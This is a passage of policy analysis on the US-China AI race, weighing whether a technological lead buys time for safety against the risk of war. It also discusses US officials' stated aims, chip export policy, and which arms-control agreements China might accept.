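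However, a lead only gives a government time to be cautious, and the government still has to choose to use it that way. By 2025 American companies were giving outside testers less time than before, even though they were ahead of their Chinese competitors. They were also racing one another, and a lead over China does not relieve that pressure.

A wider lead could also frighten the rival into sabotage or war. Suppose a wider lead reduced the chance of a catastrophic accident from 10 to 5 percent, and an accident and a war would be equally bad. The lead would be worth having if it raised the chance of war from 1 to 4 percent, but not from 1 to 8 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the danger of war should be lower if the leader's advantage grows slowly and if its rival has secure nuclear forces.

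The leading state's stated purpose for seeking an advantage also matters. According to The Korea Times, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said in December 2026 that the United States seeks neither the "strangulation of China" nor regime change, but he insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia. Chinese leaders can compare this with American chip policy, which tightened in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Mazarr's more modest aim of not falling decisively behind would be easier to reconcile with reassurance than a policy of keeping China one or two years behind.

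The agreement the leading country most wants may be the one its rival is least likely to accept. Freezing AI capabilities at their present level would leave China permanently behind, and McGuire points out that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A ban on using AI to attack nuclear command networks would be harder to verify than a limit on training, but it would not require China to accept second place.
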